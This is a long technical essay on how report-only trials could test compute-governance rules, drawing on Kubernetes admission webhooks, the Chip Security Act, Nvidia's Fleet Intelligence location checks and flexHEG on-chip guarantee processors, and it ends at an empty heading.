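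A new Square policy starts in a monitoring stage, where it only adds notes to the cluster's logs. Square then switches it to issuing warnings, and finally to denying requests. Square makes each switch first in its development and staging environments, where teams try out software before customers depend on it, and in production only when it thinks it has enough data. All three stages use the same code, so the rule that eventually blocks a request is the one Square has been monitoring.

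Some Square policies correct a request instead of refusing it, for example by making a container's files read-only. Square first tests these policies in a dry run, which logs the change they would have made, and then lets them make it. It skips the warning because the user has nothing to fix.

Square's engineers start testing a policy before the monitoring stage. They give it valid, invalid and malformed requests, then run it with real workloads on a temporary cluster. They do this because every request passes through the admission controller, so a bug there could cripple the whole cluster even if no policy was binding.

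Square also keeps a list of essential cluster components, such as `kube-proxy`, that bypass every policy. Operators with special privileges can bypass the policies too, which Square calls breakglass access. One of Square's worries is that a policy could cause an outage and then block the change that would repair it.

Once a policy is binding, Square monitors the percentage of requests refused. A high figure could come from an attack, a bug in the policy, a fault in the checker or a new application with the wrong settings, so somebody has to investigate. This is a company's description of its own tool, and it is hard to know how many outages the stages have prevented. But the precautions are sensible, and most of them are much less trouble than a failed cluster.

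### What happens when the checker doesn't answer

A webhook can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. The operator has to decide in advance whether the cluster should then let requests through unchecked (failing open) or refuse them until the webhook works again (failing closed). A flexHEG chip that halts when no renewal message arrives would also be failing closed.

Cisco warns that Kubernetes fails closed by default, rejecting requests when a webhook doesn't respond. Gatekeeper's standard installation fails open, letting those requests through, and Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* says that the audit should then find anything that got through. Styra, which sells software for managing Open Policy Agent, gives the same advice in *Fail Open Mitigation* for any webhook that covers everything on a cluster.

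Operators have good reason to be wary of failing closed. In Open Policy Agent's example, someone deletes every machine in a cluster, including those that run Gatekeeper. The cluster needs a new machine to recover, but adding one requires approval from Gatekeeper, which has nowhere to run. An administrator can fix this by deleting the webhook's registration, which Kubernetes always permits without a webhook's approval. This may fail if an automatic process keeps restoring the registration.

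Jetstack's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes a similar failure that happened during a cluster upgrade on Google's Kubernetes service. The cluster tried to update one of its own settings, but an Open Policy Agent webhook didn't respond, so the update timed out even though it hadn't broken any rule. One of the machines that control the cluster then failed its health check, restarted and failed again, which halted the upgrade. Other machines had trouble reporting that they were healthy, and Google's automatic repair system began to recreate them.

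A dry run could easily miss this danger. The `dryrun` setting determines what Gatekeeper does after it finds a violation, while the failure setting determines what the cluster does when Gatekeeper doesn't respond. If the webhook fails closed, an outage will block requests even when every rule is in `dryrun`. If it fails open, an outage lets every request through, as a normal dry run does, so the operator may not notice that Gatekeeper was down. If the operator then makes the rule binding and switches to failing closed on the same day, the dry run will have tested only the rule, and the new failure setting will go untested until the next outage.

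Square's tool writes a separate log entry when an error makes it fail open or closed. That helps when the tool can still respond, but a crashed service can't log anything. The only dependable test is to switch the checker off deliberately, preferably on a cluster running nothing important.

| | App Control for Business | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Drivers, programs and some scripts | Requests to the cluster, and objects already on it |
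| When | As the file is about to run | As the request arrives, and at each audit |
| Who sees a would-block event | Administrators, in the event logs | Administrators under `dryrun`; also the user under `warn` |
| What report-only mode never tests | The COM check, and scripts whose engines don't consult App Control | How users and automatic systems cope with a refusal, and, unless the checker fails during the trial, the failure setting |

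## Do any AI chip rules already report without blocking?

Nvidia already offers software that reports where its accelerators are but cannot stop them. A bill in the US Congress would require exporters of AI chips to have a way to check for smuggling. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but chips sold legally in other countries can end up there. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

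Both are closer to flexHEG's verification-only design than to a trial, because reporting is the rule's final form and officials can act on a report as soon as they have it. A false positive can therefore do harm even though the chip keeps running.

### The timetable in the Chip Security Act

The fullest recent version of the bill is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, submitted in June. It would give the Commerce Department these deadlines, counted from the day the bill became law:

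| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| Same day | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish a proposed rule and ask for comments |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether the mechanisms need enhancements |

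The department could make an enhancement compulsory within two years of finishing the assessment that recommended it. If it used all the time allowed, it would impose the last enhancements seven years after the bill became law.

The definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes measures that are not on the chip, such as regular audits at the customer's site and statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. It also includes location checks by ping, in which a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. The department could require different mechanisms in different regions. The rules would cover only data-centre chips outside the United States.

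Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the deadlines are too long and that audits should be random, because a smuggler who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise and was reading an earlier version, but the point about audits is good. One part of the timetable, however, may be too short. The department would have about three months between the proposed and final rules, which is little time to test a mechanism on working chips and count its errors, and the amendment doesn't require such a test.

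### When a check can't confirm where a chip is

The final rule "may include" a duty to tell the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. This duty could apply even when the mechanism finds no sign of smuggling.

Suppose chips in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur answer pings from a server in Singapore, about 300 km away. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 km per millisecond, so if an answer comes back in 5 milliseconds, the chips must be within 500 km of Singapore and can't be in China. If a cable then breaks and the traffic takes a longer route, the answer might take 40 milliseconds. The chips haven't moved, but the ping now shows only that they are within 4,000 km of Singapore, which includes a large part of China.

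The final rule would have to allow a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before a report was due. An operator given a week could wait for the cable repair, pass the next check and perhaps never have to report anything, while one given a day might have to report every chip in the building. But a smuggler could use a long grace period to move chips or invent an excuse. Huizenga leaves the number of days to the department, which would have to set it without having seen how often honest operators fail the check.

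The duty would also cover evidence of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a chip's location. Such evidence is a much better reason for suspicion than a slow reply, so it would make sense for the department to keep the two kinds of report separate.

A Reuters article in The Standard summarises the bill as requiring chipmakers to track their chips and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. The June text is looser about tracking, since audits could be enough, and it lets the department decide whether to require reports. But if the department did require them, a company might have to report a chip even if it didn't suspect that the chip had moved.

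### The clause on kill switches

The amendment also provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require any mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do. The clause's two examples are a kill switch, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

This clause means only that the section doesn't order the Commerce Secretary to require such mechanisms. It doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring them under another power, or stop a chipmaker from adding a kill switch voluntarily. A neighbouring clause leaves the department's existing enforcement powers unchanged.

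The difference matters because of the provisions on enhancements. In its later assessments, the department would have to examine methods that prevent tampering, and could examine any other method for preventing unauthorised use. It could then require the enhancements it thought appropriate. Somebody might argue that a lock on unlicensed chips was one of them. Chipmakers could fairly reply that Congress would hardly have mentioned kill switches if it meant to let the department require them the following year, and that the department would also have to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks. A court might well agree, but if Congress wants to ban such a requirement, it could avoid the argument by writing "the Secretary may not require".

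### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it in March, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

Huizenga offered the June text as an amendment to the House's version of that bill. This put it before the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House will debate, but doesn't mean the House adopted it. The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compares that bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

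The Senate's version of the defense bill already includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said he would work to get the Senate's chip provisions into the final bill, which suggests the House's version may not have them. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). President Trump had not endorsed them.

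The Korea Times describes the Senate's provision only as a crackdown on smuggling, which doesn't show whether it matches the June text. The two might differ where the bill changed between March and June. The March version called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it only as far as the department's own recommendations go. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the March version would have compelled chipmakers to share credible information about diversion. That duty became optional in June. Negotiators could restore either provision in the final bill.

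### What Nvidia's software measures

Nvidia introduced its free Fleet Intelligence software in 2025, mainly for managing data centres. Customers install it themselves. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that collects data from the customer's servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Customers can use the service to see their accelerators around the world and check their health. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also verify cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

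The software estimates a chip's location from network delays and other data about the hardware, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It only reads data, so it can't stop a job or turn a chip off. Nvidia can't use it to locate every chip it has sold, because many customers don't use the software and Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from all those who do.

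On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export compliance programmes. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power, mostly on Nvidia chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

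Nvidia says the software lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. This sounds more like a way for customers to give inspectors evidence than a system that alerts the government when a chip moves.

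Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) points out that Nvidia didn't say in its announcement when the requirement would begin, which generations of chips it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused. But Nvidia had reportedly already made cloud companies in Southeast Asia enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. A company that refused could therefore lose that preferred access, even if the rule didn't interfere with the chips it already had.

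### Is location checking too untested to require?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, has warned that the bill would require mechanisms that are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, quotes the warning and adds that burdensome rules could drive customers to foreign suppliers. He compares the bill to the strict export rules for American satellites that he voted for in Congress in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by advertising satellites with no American parts.

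Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, disagrees about the technology. He told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already had much of it.

Fleet Intelligence has strengthened Foster's case since then. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, so location checking is clearly feasible for customers who cooperate. But one leading developer may use about that many chips, and the customers chose to install the software. A smuggler would leave it off or try to fool it. Calling ordinary location checks infeasible now looks too strong, but it is still fair to say that location checking is untested in the cases the bill is meant to catch.

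The June text partly addresses the industry's worry. It calls for techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, and it doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical hardware changes. The department could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. A high rate of false positives might contribute to that burden but wouldn't by itself be enough for a waiver.

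### What a report can set off

A false report caused by a website visitor's unusual browser extension takes up a few minutes of the operator's time at most, while a false report about an exported chip could involve several companies and a government.

Under Huizenga, the Commerce Department could check an exported chip's ownership and location however it thought appropriate. It could keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it, and demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chip. A broken cable might therefore lead to inspections and requests for customer records at the Kuala Lumpur data centre.

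The amendment treats a breach of its rules as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries heavy fines and, for wilful violations, prison. Failing to confirm a chip's location would not in itself be an offence, but if the final rule included the reporting duty, a company that took too long to report the failure could be in breach even though its chips had never moved. Cautious companies would probably report anything doubtful. If a fleet of 100,000 chips had one check per chip per day, and one check in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason that nobody fixed in time, the department would receive ten false reports a day, and its inspectors would have less time for real smuggling.

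A false report could also make a company lose future business. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. An unexplained report on file might delay such a customer's next licence. The executive also said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval, so accurate reports could work in customers' favour.

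The bill's wording seems to leave room for a trial. Since the reporting duty is optional, the department could require the mechanisms in its first rule and add the duty later. In the meantime, operators could run the checks and share the number of failures and their causes, provided the department agreed not to use the results against them. Those results would give the department some basis for choosing the repair time. The amendment doesn't require such a trial.

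### Would location data test a licence check?

Foster has also proposed a rule that would block chips. In May 2025, Reuters reported that he planned a bill to make regulators write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act took up tracking, but the June text does not direct the department to require the startup block.

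Nvidia would probably resist. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Unlike a kill switch, a licence check needs no remote command, but an owner whose licence wasn't renewed might find the effect much the same.

If location reporting came first, its records would help test some parts of the licence check. Suppose a cloud company moves 200 accelerators from Malaysia to Thailand and forgets to update its licence. Comparing the location reports with the licences would reveal the mismatch, and counting such cases would give a rough idea of how many chips might fail to start because of poor paperwork. The reports could also show how many data centres lose their outside network connection, and for how long, which would matter if chips had to fetch their licences over a network.

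But the location software would never read a licence, so its reports would not have revealed the misread date in the earlier example. They also wouldn't show whether the chip could verify the authority's signature or whether its clock was right.

Foster's check would also differ in timing, because it would run when the chip starts, while a location check can run every day as the chip works. A chip might go months without a restart, and then a power cut could force every chip in a data centre to restart at once, each needing a valid licence. A year of daily location checks would provide little evidence of whether the licensing system could handle that many requests.

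A chip's location also doesn't identify the person using it. TecnoAndroid makes this point about rented computing, where a customer in one country can use chips in another without importing anything. If a licence restricted both where a chip could be and who could use it, location data would test only the first restriction.

The records would also leave out most of the chips that matter for a general licensing rule. The June text doesn't apply to chips in the United States. A data centre abroad that satisfied the department through audits might produce only a signed inventory once or twice a year, with no data from the chips. Somebody would have to run the licence check in report-only mode to find out how often it would wrongly stop a chip.

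## What would a chip need to run a rule in report-only mode?

A search of the three flexHEG reports and some later proposals for chip governance found no report-only stage for new rules, though one may exist elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie (2025) come closest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where they suggest that the first firmware versions should expire after about a month so that the signatories can fix bugs quickly. But the rules would already be binding when the bugs appeared. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, mentions a tamper-resistant log only as future work.

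*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement on chips is still largely at the proposal stage, which may be why nobody has planned a trial. The design below combines published parts, mostly from Petrie and Aarne, and the combination is untested.

### What the chip could check

A rule can only use information that reaches the guarantee processor. In the flexHEG version that gives the processor the most reliable information, the processor has an interlock, a component on the accelerator's main data path that can monitor or stop what enters the accelerator without relying on the accelerator's own reports.

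Petrie and Aarne think the best place for outside developers to build the interlock is the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre. An interlock beside the accelerator's memory could monitor more activity, but on an H100 it would have to handle about 3,000 GB a second, compared with 128 GB a second on the route to the wider network.

The network controller misses some traffic. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, the 72 accelerators in a rack exchange data over separate links, and the network controllers carry the traffic between racks. This hardly matters for a rule about jobs on more than 5,000 chips, because such a job would need at least 70 racks, but a job that fitted into one rack could go unnoticed.

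A would-block event from the interlock would contain the time, the ID numbers of the sending and receiving devices, the amount of data, and the limit the traffic exceeded. If the rule would have slowed the traffic instead of stopping it, the event should also include by how much and for how long.

Another possibility is to take snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times. The guarantee processor would store only a hash of each snapshot, a short value computed from its data. At an audit, the developer would hand over the full snapshots, along with the code and input data that led from one to the next. The auditor would check the snapshots against the hashes, which wouldn't match if anyone had altered the data.

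The chip can't apply a rule to a hash, so it can't produce a would-block event from one. The auditor would have to write the event, perhaps months later, giving the times and hashes of the snapshots and the reason the work broke the rule, so snapshots are a poor basis for a short trial. They could still help an auditor check an event from another source if the developer had kept the full copies.

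Developers could also declare what a job computes by submitting a compute graph, which lists the job's operations, the data each one uses and where the results go. The guarantee processor could check the declaration by repeating a random sample of the calculations.

If the developer declares the whole graph in advance, the chip can apply the rule before the job starts. The event would then contain a hash of the declaration and the operation that broke the rule. But some models choose their next operations based on the data, so their developers would have to declare each operation as it happened. A violation might then not appear until weeks into the job, and the event would need to include both the operation and the job's running total.

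Suppose a rule limits a training job to 10²⁶ operations. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count operations across many chips. Each interlock lists the chips whose work could have contributed to the data it holds, with an operation count for each, and attaches the list to any data it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for each chip already there, which avoids counting the same work twice.

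A binding rule would stop the job at 10²⁶ operations. In report-only mode the job continues, and every later operation also breaks the rule. If the chip logged each one, a single long job could fill the log, so the chip should record one event when the job crosses the limit and keep a running count after that.

Rules about the size of a job are easiest to check when chips join a cluster. In the version with outside approval, a service checks each guarantee processor's list of partners and sends back the public keys needed for the links.

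During a trial, the service could apply both the old and new rules but use only the old one to make its decision. It would log the would-block event itself, including the device numbers, the job size, the licence it examined and the reason for the result. The chips would need no new firmware because the new rule would run on the service's computers. This is probably the safest kind of trial for a rule that depends only on the declaration and the licence.

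A failure of the service could still delay jobs, since the chips can't form a cluster without the keys. If the binding rules don't already require outside approval, it would be better for the chips to look up the keys in a stored table, an alternative Petrie and Aarne suggest. The service would then receive only a copy of each request, so if it failed, the trial would lose some data but no jobs would be delayed.

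### From a signed update to a would-block event

When a new rule has to run on the chip itself, the trial could work like this:

1. The signatories sign a single file that contains the new rule, its mode (report-only) and the date the trial ends.
2. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and loads the new rule beside the old ruleset, which stays binding.
3. When a job is about to start, the processor collects the facts, such as the number of chips and the licence, and gives identical copies to the old ruleset and the new rule.
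4. The old ruleset alone decides whether the job may start.
5. If the new rule's answer is "not allowed", the processor signs a would-block event and stores it.
6. On the end date, the new rule stops running. To make it binding, the signatories have to sign another update.

Because the signatures cover the whole file, an owner can't change a binding rule to report-only mode, and a single signatory can't make a report-only rule binding. The chip should reject a file that doesn't specify a mode, because choosing a default would be risky. In Gatekeeper, for example, a rule starts blocking if the user forgets to set the mode.

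Petrie and Aarne suggest that a smaller majority of signatories could approve minor changes, such as adjusting a number within an agreed range. Switching a rule from report-only to binding shouldn't count as a minor change. Otherwise, that majority could make a rule binding when the other signatories had agreed only to test it.

The trial also needs its own end date, separate from the firmware's expiry. If each firmware version lasts a month, a 90-day trial would span several updates, and each new version would have to carry the trial rule and preserve its log. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the signatories extend the current firmware if they couldn't all agree on a replacement. That shouldn't extend the trial too, or the trial could continue without a decision, as many website trials did.

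The log doesn't need much secure memory. Each entry could include a hash of the previous entry, and the guarantee processor could keep the latest hash in a small protected store. The entries themselves could sit on an ordinary drive, because altering or deleting one would cause a hash mismatch. This fits the hardware that Petrie and Aarne ask for, which includes room for months of logs and secure memory that can be used to detect changes to less trusted memory.

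### Keeping the result away from the off switch

A trial rule could write only to the log, with no connection to the parts of the system that withhold keys or that halt or slow the chip. This would be safer than the simplest design, a line of code that checks the mode before the rule blocks anything. A bug in that line would make the rule binding, much as Safari enforced a website policy that it should only have tested.

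The results of a report-only trial could still stop a chip indirectly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that chips regularly report whether they comply, and that a licensing or oversight authority check the reports. If the authority saw events that a trial rule would have blocked, it might refuse to renew the chip's licence. The regular report should therefore cover only binding rules, and the trial's results should go in a separate message that has no effect on renewal.

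Duplicate guarantee processors could also let a trial rule lock down a chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a design for countries that don't trust each other, in which each of two blocs supplies a processor and the chip locks down if the two disagree. If one processor read the licence date with the day first and the other with the month first, they could disagree about a trial rule and trigger a lockdown. The comparison that triggers a lockdown should therefore leave out trial results. Disagreements about those results would still be worth logging, because they would reveal faults that need fixing before the rule becomes binding.

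### How much the chip would have to store

The most complete log would describe every kernel, a small program that an accelerator runs as one step of a job. As a rough estimate, Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe, or 10 KB a second per chip. A job on 100,000 chips would then produce 1 GB of records a second, and a job on a million chips would produce 10 GB a second, faster than a solid-state drive can write.

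Those totals are a problem only for a device that stores the record of the whole job. A chip that stored only its own records would need 864 MB a day, or about 78 GB for a 90-day trial, which would fit on a cheap drive. However, the estimate depends heavily on how many kernels the job runs per second. At 1,000 short kernels a second, each chip would need 86 GB a day.

A trial could record much less. Suppose each chip stores a 1 KB summary every day, plus 1 KB for each would-block event, and that the new rule wrongly flags one 10,000-chip job a day:

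| What the log contains | 100,000 chips, one day | 100,000 chips, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every kernel | 86.4 TB | 7,776 TB |
| Daily summaries and would-block events | 110 MB | 9.9 GB |

The smaller log takes up nearly 800,000 times less space. The daily summary should include the number of jobs the rule checked, how many it would have allowed, how often it failed to finish, and how many hours it ran, so nobody mistakes a crashed rule for a harmless one.

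The saving comes mostly from discarding the details of what the rule allowed. If a faulty rule allowed an unlicensed job on 8,000 chips, it would appear in the summary as one more allowed job, and nobody could find the mistake later. A would-block event about a single kernel might also be hard to understand without a record of the kernels that ran before it.

As a reasonable compromise, each chip could keep full records for the past week, about 6 GB at the original estimate, and overwrite the oldest ones. After a would-block event, the chip would save the records from just before it. It could also save full details of a random 1% of the jobs it allowed, so reviewers could check them for missed violations.

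Some rules need even fewer records. The list of operation counts in the example above takes about 30 MB for a job on a million chips, so a chip could apply the 10²⁶ limit without storing the whole compute graph.

### Who could read the logs

Developers would have good reason to keep these logs private. A full record of kernels could reveal how a company trains its models, and even a short would-block event shows the size of a job and when it started. The published proposals describe three ways to limit access, and each affects a trial differently.

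The logs could stay on the developer's premises unless there was an incident, an arrangement Petrie and Aarne compare to an aircraft's black box. During a trial, the rule's authors would then depend on developers to read the logs and report any problems. A developer would readily report that the rule would have stopped one of its jobs, but it would have less reason to report that the rule had missed something.

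Regulators could instead receive the logs after a fixed delay, once the secrets in them are less valuable. This suits an investigation better than a trial. With a six-month delay, the first entry from a 90-day trial would arrive three months after the trial ended. The signatories would have to decide without the evidence or postpone the decision.

The last option is to send only aggregates. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could combine detailed records into a signed statement that omits the details. In the misread-date example, the rule's authors might learn the same day that one job had produced 10,000 would-block events, all attributed to an expired licence. That would make them suspicious, but they would need to see the licence to find the fault. Aggregates can also reveal more than intended. If only one company in a country runs jobs of that size, the national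 total describes that company's work.

Daily aggregates would probably work best for most trials, with the details kept on site for an inspector to read if something looked wrong. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an outside representative examine sensitive records in a controlled place and leave with only what they can remember.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest that the developer reproduce the false positive with a different job that it doesn't mind showing. This would be easy with the misread date, because any large job with the same licence would do. It might be much harder if software had mistaken a secret but lawful training method for a forbidden one, since the method itself could have caused the error.

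### Rerunning a corrected rule on old logs

After correcting the date code, the rule's writers could start another 90-day trial, but running the corrected rule on the stored logs first would be quicker. This takes a few hours of ordinary computing, needs no signatures, and can't interrupt a job. Developers could do it on their own premises and report only the results.

The log has to contain the original licence for this to work. If the log has only the date the faulty code read, 11 April, the corrected rule will also treat the licence as expired.

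A log that records only would-block events can also make a bad correction look good. Suppose a second licensing authority writes its dates with the month first, so that a licence valid until 4 November says 11/04. The faulty rule read these licences correctly and allowed the jobs, so it logged no events for them. Changing the code to read every date with the day first removes all 10,000 false positives when the rule is rerun on the stored events, and adds no new ones. But the corrected rule would read the second authority's licences as having expired on 11 April and would stop its customers' jobs. Logging a random sample of allowed jobs as well might have revealed the problem.

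Rerunning old logs also doesn't show how long the rule takes on a guarantee processor, or what happens when an outside service is slow to answer. It is a good way to reject a bad correction quickly, but a correction that passes still needs a short trial on real chips.

### How report-only code can stop work anyway

A rule can overload the system that runs it even in report-only mode. In 2019, the internet company Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, tested new rules in this mode, which it called simulated mode, to measure their false positives. One rule pushed processor use to 100% on Cloudflare's machines around the world, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages.

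The cause was a search pattern that could take an enormous number of steps to check a piece of text. Checking text this way used up the processing power the machines needed to deliver web pages (Cloudflare, 2019). Report-only mode stopped the rule from blocking requests but didn't limit how much processing power it could use.

A chip rule could fail in the same way. Suppose it checks that no chip appears twice in a job's declaration by comparing every pair of identity numbers. This takes 4,950 comparisons in a test with 100 chips, but about 50 million for a job on 10,000 chips. Every guarantee processor in the cluster might have to do all of them before the job could start.

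Turning off a trial rule can also be dangerous. In December 2025, Cloudflare tried to disable test rules that its internal logging system used to evaluate new rules before release. Converge Digest reports that the change reached the whole fleet within seconds and triggered an old bug in the software that processed the rules. The network failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

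Chip owners could find it harder to recover from a faulty update. The new rule would arrive as a firmware update to a processor that all the accelerator's data might pass through. Ansari calls this processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The owner would have to wait for the signatories to approve a fix, because the chip would reject older firmware.

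Even collecting the facts for a rule can interfere with a job. The method for counting operations requires each accelerator to restart at the beginning to clear its memory. It also halts outgoing data if the accelerator does more work during the transfer than the attached count allows. Both steps make the count more reliable, but in a trial it would be better to let the data through and mark the count as uncertain.

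O'Gara and colleagues warn in general terms that governance components must not interfere with how chips perform in AI training. For a report-only rule, that would require at least these precautions:

- The trial rule runs on its own processor core, with its own memory and a copy of the facts. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small management cores on each GPU, so finding a spare one may be feasible.
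- The rule has a fixed time limit. If it runs over, the guarantee processor stops it and logs the failure, and the job doesn't wait.
- The trial has its own log space. When that is full, the processor drops new entries and counts how many it has dropped.
- If the rule crashes, it stays off and the binding rules keep running.
- The owner can turn off the trial rule without anyone's signature, and the log records when this happened. Since the rule doesn't bind anybody, the only loss is some data.

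Engineers should test the last two precautions on a small cluster first, given what happened when Cloudflare turned off its test rules. Owners should also install the update on a few machines at a time, because none of these precautions would help if the installation failed.

If isolation keeps jobs from waiting for the new rule, the trial won't show how much the rule would delay them once it was binding. The log can record how long each check took, which gives a rough estimate. For a better estimate, engineers could put the rule on the real data path of a test cluster and measure how much longer the same job takes.

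## What can the logs show about a rule's effects?

Suppose the licence rule runs in report-only mode for 30 days on a fleet of 100,000 chips. In that time, operators start 40 jobs that each link more than 5,000 chips, and 39 of the jobs have a valid licence. The log ends up with 37,200 would-block events, which reviewers trace to three causes:

| Cause | Events | Jobs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
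| The rule read the licence date with the month first | 30,000 | 3 | False positives |
| Chips with one firmware version had the wrong time after a restart | 1,200 | 1 | False positives |
| The job had no licence | 6,000 | 1 | Real violation |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the would-block rate depends on the unit. Over 3 million chip-days (one chip-day is one chip observed for one day), the fleet had only about one false event per 100 chip-days. But those events came from four of the 39 licensed jobs, so a binding rule would have stopped about one lawful job in ten.

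The job rate is more useful for deciding whether to make the rule binding. Calculating it requires a count of the jobs the rule allowed, because four wrongly flagged jobs would matter much less among 4,000 jobs.

Breaking the events down by chip, firmware version and type of work helps show what needs fixing. The clock fault here calls for a firmware update and no change to the rule. Events from only a few chips would suggest faulty machines. On a training cluster of 504 GPUs, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). If would-block events were as concentrated, few machines would have a rate close to the fleet-wide average.

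A breakdown by firmware version can also mislead. If only one company uses a certain version, that company's unusual work might be causing the events, rather than the firmware. Running the same job on two versions would show whether the firmware is responsible.

### Thirty thousand events from one fault

Reviewers need to group events by cause before they count them. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, did something similar with 855 days of error logs from a system with 1,168 GPUs. When a GPU logged the same error again within five seconds, they counted the entries as one. Extending the window to 20 seconds made no notable difference. They also matched the errors with the scheduler's records to find which jobs had failed.

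Merging repeats would help if a chip kept retrying a blocked job and logged an event each time, but not with the misread date, where each chip in each of three jobs logged one event, for a total of 30,000. Reviewers would have to group those events by job, and then combine the jobs whose evidence shows the same mistake, in this case a swapped day and month.

The rule could attach a reason code to each event, but codes are often too broad. "Licence expired" would cover a misread date, a wrong clock and a licence that really had expired. A reviewer who checked a few of these events and found them harmless might dismiss the rest, including a real violation. It is safer to group events by details such as the licence number, the date the rule read, the chip's clock and the firmware version.

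Both counts are worth keeping because the number of causes shows how much needs repair, while the number of jobs shows how much damage the rule would do without those repairs.

### When one chip can stop the whole job

Some false positives affect one chip at a time. A memory error might garble the licence on a single chip, for example. If the chance of this is *p* per chip-day, a chip gets through the day without a false positive with probability 1 − *p*. If the chips fail independently, all *N* chips in a job get through with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one false positive stops the job is therefore:

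1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the risk grows quickly with the size of the job:

| Chips in the job | Chance of a false stop in one day | Chance in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 63% | Almost certain |

Hardware failures follow roughly the same pattern. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements in which, for jobs with more than 32 GPUs, the average time between failures fell in proportion to the number of GPUs. The formula assumes that a problem on any chip stops the job, which isn't always true. Cui and colleagues found that about a third of the jobs that had an error on the links between GPUs still finished successfully.

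A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 might be bearable, because large jobs often fail anyway. Meta's Llama 3 run had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day, and false positives at this rate would have added about one every six days. If each came from a single chip, the operator could swap the machine containing it for a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model. The automatic system that Lablup describes typically retried after 11 minutes. But if the fault were in the licence or the rule itself, every restart would fail the same way.

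### What a trial with no false positives proves

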